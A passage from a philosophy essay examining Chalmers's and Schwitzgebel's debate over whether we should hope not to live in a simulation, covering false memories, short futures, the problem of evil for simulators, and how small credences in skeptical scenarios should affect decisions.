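In his original commentary, Schwitzgebel also lets the simulators repair any inconsistencies that people in the city start to notice, and rewrite people's memories. Chalmers calls this mind control. He accepts that it might make smaller simulations possible, but he thinks a convincing city would still need a fairly detailed model of the world outside.

Chalmers then sets mind control aside as a separate skeptical problem. Descartes's demon could tamper with our reasoning until we doubted that two plus three is five. Chalmers thinks such doubts are particularly hard to defeat, but he doesn't attribute them to simulation, because someone could also control a mind outside a simulation. Simulators could also show a person an immersive film of life in New York without simulating anything outside her, as long as they controlled her choices tightly enough to keep her to the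 script. Chalmers says we perhaps can't rule this out, but he doesn't count it as life in a simulation. From then on, he restricts the simulation hypothesis to cases without mind control.

This isn't a good reason to set aside false memories. A New Yorker with invented memories of San Francisco can still add two and three and reason as well as anyone else, but she starts from a false belief about last week. Seeding involves even less interference, because the simulators choose the memories before the person exists and don't need to alter her mind afterward.

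Changing the definition doesn't remove the worry, either. Whether we should hope that we aren't sims depends partly on whether sims are more likely than other people to have false memories. Chalmers says that simulation offers "an especially natural route to mind control", because code may be easier to manipulate than brains. So if we learned that we were in a simulation, we should become more confident that someone had edited our memories, even if the editing, rather than the simulation, would be what made them false.

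Godfrey-Smith made a related point in January 2025. He had written that to seriously suspect you're in a simulation is to suspect that your memories "might be cooked up". Chalmers replied that someone who accepts simulation realism can suspect they're in a simulation without doubting their memory. Godfrey-Smith agreed that they can, but asked what reason they would have to trust their memory when, by their own account, hidden agents with unknown motives control it.

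Simulation realism implies that our memories are true if the simulation contains the events we remember, but it gives us no reason to think that it does. Chalmers's argument about consistency is the right kind of answer, because if false memories are hard to coordinate, memories that fit together are probably genuine. But we have to rely on memory to check that they fit together. If the simulators repair contradictions and then make us forget them, our world will seem consistent however badly they built it. Chalmers can answer Godfrey-Smith only for simulations without mind control, and he doesn't estimate how many simulations are like that.

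### The risk of a short future

The argument about consistency doesn't address Schwitzgebel's worry that sims can't count on their world lasting until tomorrow. Chalmers can argue that the past and distant places are hard to fake because they leave evidence in the present, such as memories, photographs and voices on the phone. The future hasn't left any evidence, so simulators who plan to end the simulation tonight don't need to fake any. Chalmers mentions the world ending suddenly, but only as one of the things we might reasonably worry about if we had an imperfect creator.

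The difficulty of faking a past may make short futures more common. Schwitzgebel notes that a simulator might be able to copy our whole world, or return it to a saved point, change a few things and restart it. Suppose, as Chalmers expects, that simulators can get consistent memories only by running a complete history. After running one, they could save the result and start any number of copies, all with the right fossils, photographs and memories. If they saved the world this morning and ran a thousand copies for one day each, while the original continued, only one in 1,001 of the people who remember this morning would still exist tomorrow. We don't know whether simulators would do this, but they would have a reason to reuse a history that was hard to produce.

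## Would it be worse to live in a simulation?

Even if our simulation is large and long-lasting, so that most of our beliefs are true, life in it might still be worth less than life outside. In *Reality+*, Chalmers argues that it would be worth roughly the same. Simulation realism removes the common worry that a simulated life would be an illusion. If the friends, mountains and work in a simulated world are real, a person can get real value from them.

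Chalmers tests this against Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives you whatever experiences you choose. Nozick thought we'd have good reason not to plug in, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we are. Chalmers argues that we can live a good life in a virtual world, whether or not we could in Nozick's machine, partly because people in a virtual world can make their own choices.

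He also argues that life in a virtual world about as complex as ordinary reality is roughly as valuable as life on a matching terraformed planet, meaning one that engineers have made habitable. Since he holds that life on the terraformed planet is roughly as valuable as ordinary life, he concludes that life in the virtual world is too. The argument is persuasive within its scope. Settlers on a new planet might miss ancient forests and a long history, but their marriages and discoveries would not be worth much less.

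However, simulators can delete a simulation whenever they like, whereas the engineers can't delete a finished terraformed planet. The comparison suggests that being artificial makes a world little worse, but it doesn't show whether being in somebody's power does. Chalmers writes, in a line Schwitzgebel quotes in his 2022 essay, that life in a world made by simulators seems "no worse than being in a universe created by a god", but how bad that would be depends on the god.

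### The simulator as a god

In the second half of his 2024 commentary, Schwitzgebel supposes we know that any simulation we live in is large and stable, and that billions of people in it live roughly the lives they think they live. He still thinks we should hope we don't live in one, because a simulation has a maker.

Schwitzgebel argues that if Zeus is a god, our simulator is one too. The simulator chose to launch our world, exists outside our space, and may be able to work miracles or destroy everything. In their own world, the simulator might be "some foolish adolescent gamer living in their parents' basement". For Schwitzgebel, "god" is a relational term, so someone can be a god relative to our world and not relative to their own. Chalmers hesitates to use the word because he wouldn't want to worship a simulator, but the argument doesn't depend on the word. Schwitzgebel used to call himself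 an atheist, and in *The Weirdness of the World* he says that skeptical possibilities, including the possibility that we live in a simulation, have made him an agnostic.

He then tries to work out what the simulator is like by looking at the world, which contains a great deal of suffering that seems unnecessary, from tooth decay to the Holocaust. The simulator either can't prevent this suffering or prefers not to.

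Schwitzgebel calls a simulator who couldn't have stopped Hitler "pathetic", since a well-timed heart attack would have done it without looking like a miracle. He thinks such a simulator is less likely, because anyone with the power to create a world can probably adjust it too.

That's reasonable, but the simulators might not know what to adjust. If they just set a few laws of physics running, as Chalmers suggests, they could change any number in the program, but they'd have to find out which numbers made up Hitler's heart. They might not even know that anyone inside was suffering. Not knowing would make them less cruel, but they would still have created billions of people without any way of checking on them, so Schwitzgebel's conclusion that our creators seem "cruel or at best grossly irresponsible" would still apply.

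If the simulators prefer not to intervene, they might be gamers who enjoy our wars, or scientists who regard us as lab animals. Theologians have offered kinder explanations. Leibniz held that this is the best of all possible worlds, which would mean that preventing the Holocaust would have led to something even worse. Eleonore Stump suggests that God gives each person only the suffering they need for their best chance to flourish. Schwitzgebel replies that we would then have to believe that a three-year-old's slow death from Tay-Sachs disease couldn't have been quicker without making the world worse, or that starving to death is some children's best chance of getting what they most deeply want.

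He grants that neither view is strictly impossible. Following David Hume, he says that someone who already knew for certain that an all-powerful, benevolent God existed might be justified in accepting one of them. But nobody who looked at the world without assuming its maker was good would conclude that every agony in it serves a purpose.

Schwitzgebel concludes that our world is ethically worse if it's a simulation than if its evils come from indifferent natural forces. He compares this to a child's death, which is worse if it results from murder or neglect than from an unforeseeable accident. The comparison with neglect works only if simulators have a duty to look after us. He says they do, because they are responsible for our existence and for how happy or miserable we are.

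He defends this duty in a November 2025 blog post, *We Are God's Equals in Intrinsic Moral Value*, which adapts an argument from his earlier work with Mara Garza. He imagines an adolescent simulator who wants to kill you for fun and says you can't complain because you owe them your whole life, which has been worth living. Schwitzgebel compares the simulator to a couple who give their son eight happy years and then painlessly kill him to save money for a boat. The couple would never have had him if they'd had to support him until he was eighteen, but that doesn't excuse them. Schwitzgebel thinks simulators, like parents, have special obligations to those they create.

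### Worse for the world, or worse for us?

Chalmers replies that Schwitzgebel's objection is "a simple twist on the familiar problem of evil", the argument that a benevolent god wouldn't permit so much suffering. He thinks the simulation hypothesis combines the claim that someone created our world with the claim that computation underlies it. Since the objection concerns only the first claim, he argues, Schwitzgebel's conclusion should be "Let's hope there's not a creator".

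Chalmers is right about that, but it doesn't weaken the objection. Every simulation has a creator, so if we should hope there isn't a creator, we should also hope we aren't in a simulation. His point matters most to people who already believe in a creator, because the simulation hypothesis may not make the problem any worse for them.

Chalmers says that the usual defences of a benevolent god also apply to a simulator, and are "about as convincing or unconvincing" as they are for a god. For example, the good in our world might outweigh the evil, so that creating it, perhaps alongside other good worlds, was better than not creating it.

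Hume's point suggests that some of these defences are weaker when applied to a simulator. People who believe in God's goodness on other grounds can infer that God has reasons they can't see, but we have no such grounds for thinking a simulator is good. Chalmers's example also leaves out the duties of creators. Even if it justifies starting our world, it doesn't justify leaving Tay-Sachs disease in it afterward. Parents still have to call a doctor for a sick child, even if the child's life is worth living and they have other, healthier children.

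Chalmers doesn't rely heavily on these defences. He suspects that if our world has a creator, the creator is "at best morally imperfect". But we already know how much suffering there is, and he isn't sure that learning about an imperfect creator would make things much worse. Schwitzgebel says such a creator would make the *world* worse, and Chalmers replies that the situation might not be worse *for us*. We might have more reason both to fear a sudden end and to hope for an afterlife.

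Schwitzgebel's analogy mainly supports his claim about the world. A child who dies at three loses the same years whether the cause is neglect or accident, so the two cases differ in what somebody did. Chalmers's reply is about how well our own lives go, and he could be right about that even if Schwitzgebel is right about the world.

Schwitzgebel needs only the claim about the world to support his title, *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, because we can hope for things that make no difference to our own lives. For example, if we hear that a fire abroad has killed a family, we can hope it wasn't arson.

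His argument may also apply to our own lives. Many people think a secret betrayal by your spouse makes your life worse, even if you never find out and nothing else changes. If being wronged is bad for you in itself, being neglected by the person who made you could be too.

The possibility of an afterlife also gives only weak grounds for hope. Simulators could presumably save people who die and run them again somewhere else. But if the state of this world is evidence that the simulators are cruel or careless, it's also evidence that any afterlife they provided might be bad.

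### A simulation with one conscious person

Schwitzgebel's second argument assumes that the people around us are conscious. The philosopher Grace Helton considers a simulation in which only one person is conscious and everyone else is a mock-up. According to Chalmers's 2024 reply to her, she thinks simulators might build many such simulations because they could be more efficient or more ethical to run. The ethical advantage would be that mock-ups can't suffer.

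That possibility complicates the problem of evil. Godfrey-Smith says that simulating billions of people in full detail would take a "peculiar malaria-embracing malice" and a great deal of effort, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone would do it. Helton's simulators could include malaria without being malicious, as long as the patients only seemed to be ill. Simulators who faked more of the world's suffering this way would seem kinder, but you would share the world with fewer real people.

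Helton argues that being alone in this way would be very bad, because for most of us knowledge of other people matters far more than most other knowledge. Chalmers thinks the other people's minds are what's valuable, rather than our knowledge of them. If your friends are conscious but you believe it for bad reasons, you're only a little worse off than if you knew it, but you're much worse off if they aren't conscious. He agrees that a world without other conscious minds would be very bad for most people, though a gardener or a mathematician may get much of life's value from things other than people.

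Chalmers accepts that a fact can make your life much worse even if you never discover it and it doesn't change your experiences. This makes it harder for him to dismiss Schwitzgebel's argument. He can't assume that having a negligent creator makes no difference to our lives just because the amount of suffering is the same.

In answering Helton, Chalmers separates two claims about the value of simulated life:

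1. Life in a simulated world is roughly as good as life in a matching unsimulated world, with the same structure and corresponding minds.
2. If we are in a simulation, things are roughly as good as if we are not.

Helton's case is a problem only for the second claim, because we may be more likely to be alone if we're in a simulation. The first claim survives, since being the only conscious person is just as bad in an unsimulated world. Chalmers thinks population weighting keeps the probability of being alone low, but even a small increase would make simulated life a little worse in expectation. He therefore allows that we may all have "some reason to hope" that we aren't simulated.

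In his reply to Schwitzgebel, however, he says he would "hesitate to endorse" the claim that we should hope we aren't in one. These statements are consistent, because other considerations can outweigh "some reason". But Chalmers gives a probability of at least one in ten that a simulation containing us would be small. Suppose life in a small simulation is worth half as much as life in a large one, and life in a large one is worth as much as life outside. Then the expected value of simulated life is

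(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95

of the value of unsimulated life. If a little extra risk of being alone gives us some reason to hope, a 5 percent loss should give us more. Chalmers would need something good about simulations to make up for it, and the only candidate he mentions is hope for things like an afterlife.

Small simulations, like Helton's case, threaten only the second claim. Schwitzgebel's argument about evil also threatens the first, because it compares two worlds with the same people and suffering, but only one has a maker who allowed that suffering. The terraforming comparison supports the first claim but doesn't address this difference.

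### What a small credence should change

The Los Angeles Times ran Schwitzgebel's 2022 essay under the headline "Is life a simulation? If so, be very afraid". In his repost of the essay, he says we should instead treat the possibility like other small risks we can't control, with "a slight shift toward favoring short-term outcomes over long-term ones".

He explains the shift in "1% Skepticism", a chapter of *The Weirdness of the World*. One Sunday, he couldn't decide whether to weed his garden or read Jorge Luis Borges. Reading was worth 2 units in the short term and 1 in the long term, while weeding was worth −1 and 4, so each came to 3. He then allowed a 1 percent chance that some radically skeptical scenario was true, such as a dream or a brief simulation, and a 50 percent chance that the long-term benefits would disappear if it was. This multiplies the long-term benefits by 0.995:

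- Reading: 2 + (0.995 × 1) = 2.995
- Weeding: −1 + (0.995 × 4) = 2.980

He read Borges. The difference is tiny, and it mattered only because the options were so evenly balanced.

Doubting that other people exist could make a person more selfish. If Schwitzgebel is only 99.8 percent sure that you exist, he has slightly less reason to make sacrifices for you. But he points out that selfish choices, such as those about money and careers, often bring benefits only in the long term, while kindness is often pleasant right away. If he is 99.5 percent sure of the future, he should discount his own later gains more than your immediate ones.

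Godfrey-Smith thinks Chalmers's credence of at least 25 percent in the simulation hypothesis should have larger effects and change decisions where we get little feedback about the results, such as those about voting, charities and wills. He asks whether it makes sense for someone who thinks they're in a simulation to pay to protect places they'll never visit, and says the answer depends on the kind of simulation they have in mind.

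In a large simulation, a distant rainforest and the people who live there are real. Someone donating to protect the forest needs to worry only about simulations that leave it out. If those make up a tenth of Chalmers's 25 percent probability that we live in a simulation, the expected value of the donation falls by 2.5 percent, which is probably less than the donor's uncertainty about whether the charity works. If they make up nine-tenths, as someone at the top of Schwitzgebel's range might think, it falls by 22.5 percent, enough to change where some people give. Wills carry an extra risk because they take effect only after we die, and even a simulation that includes every rainforest could end before then.
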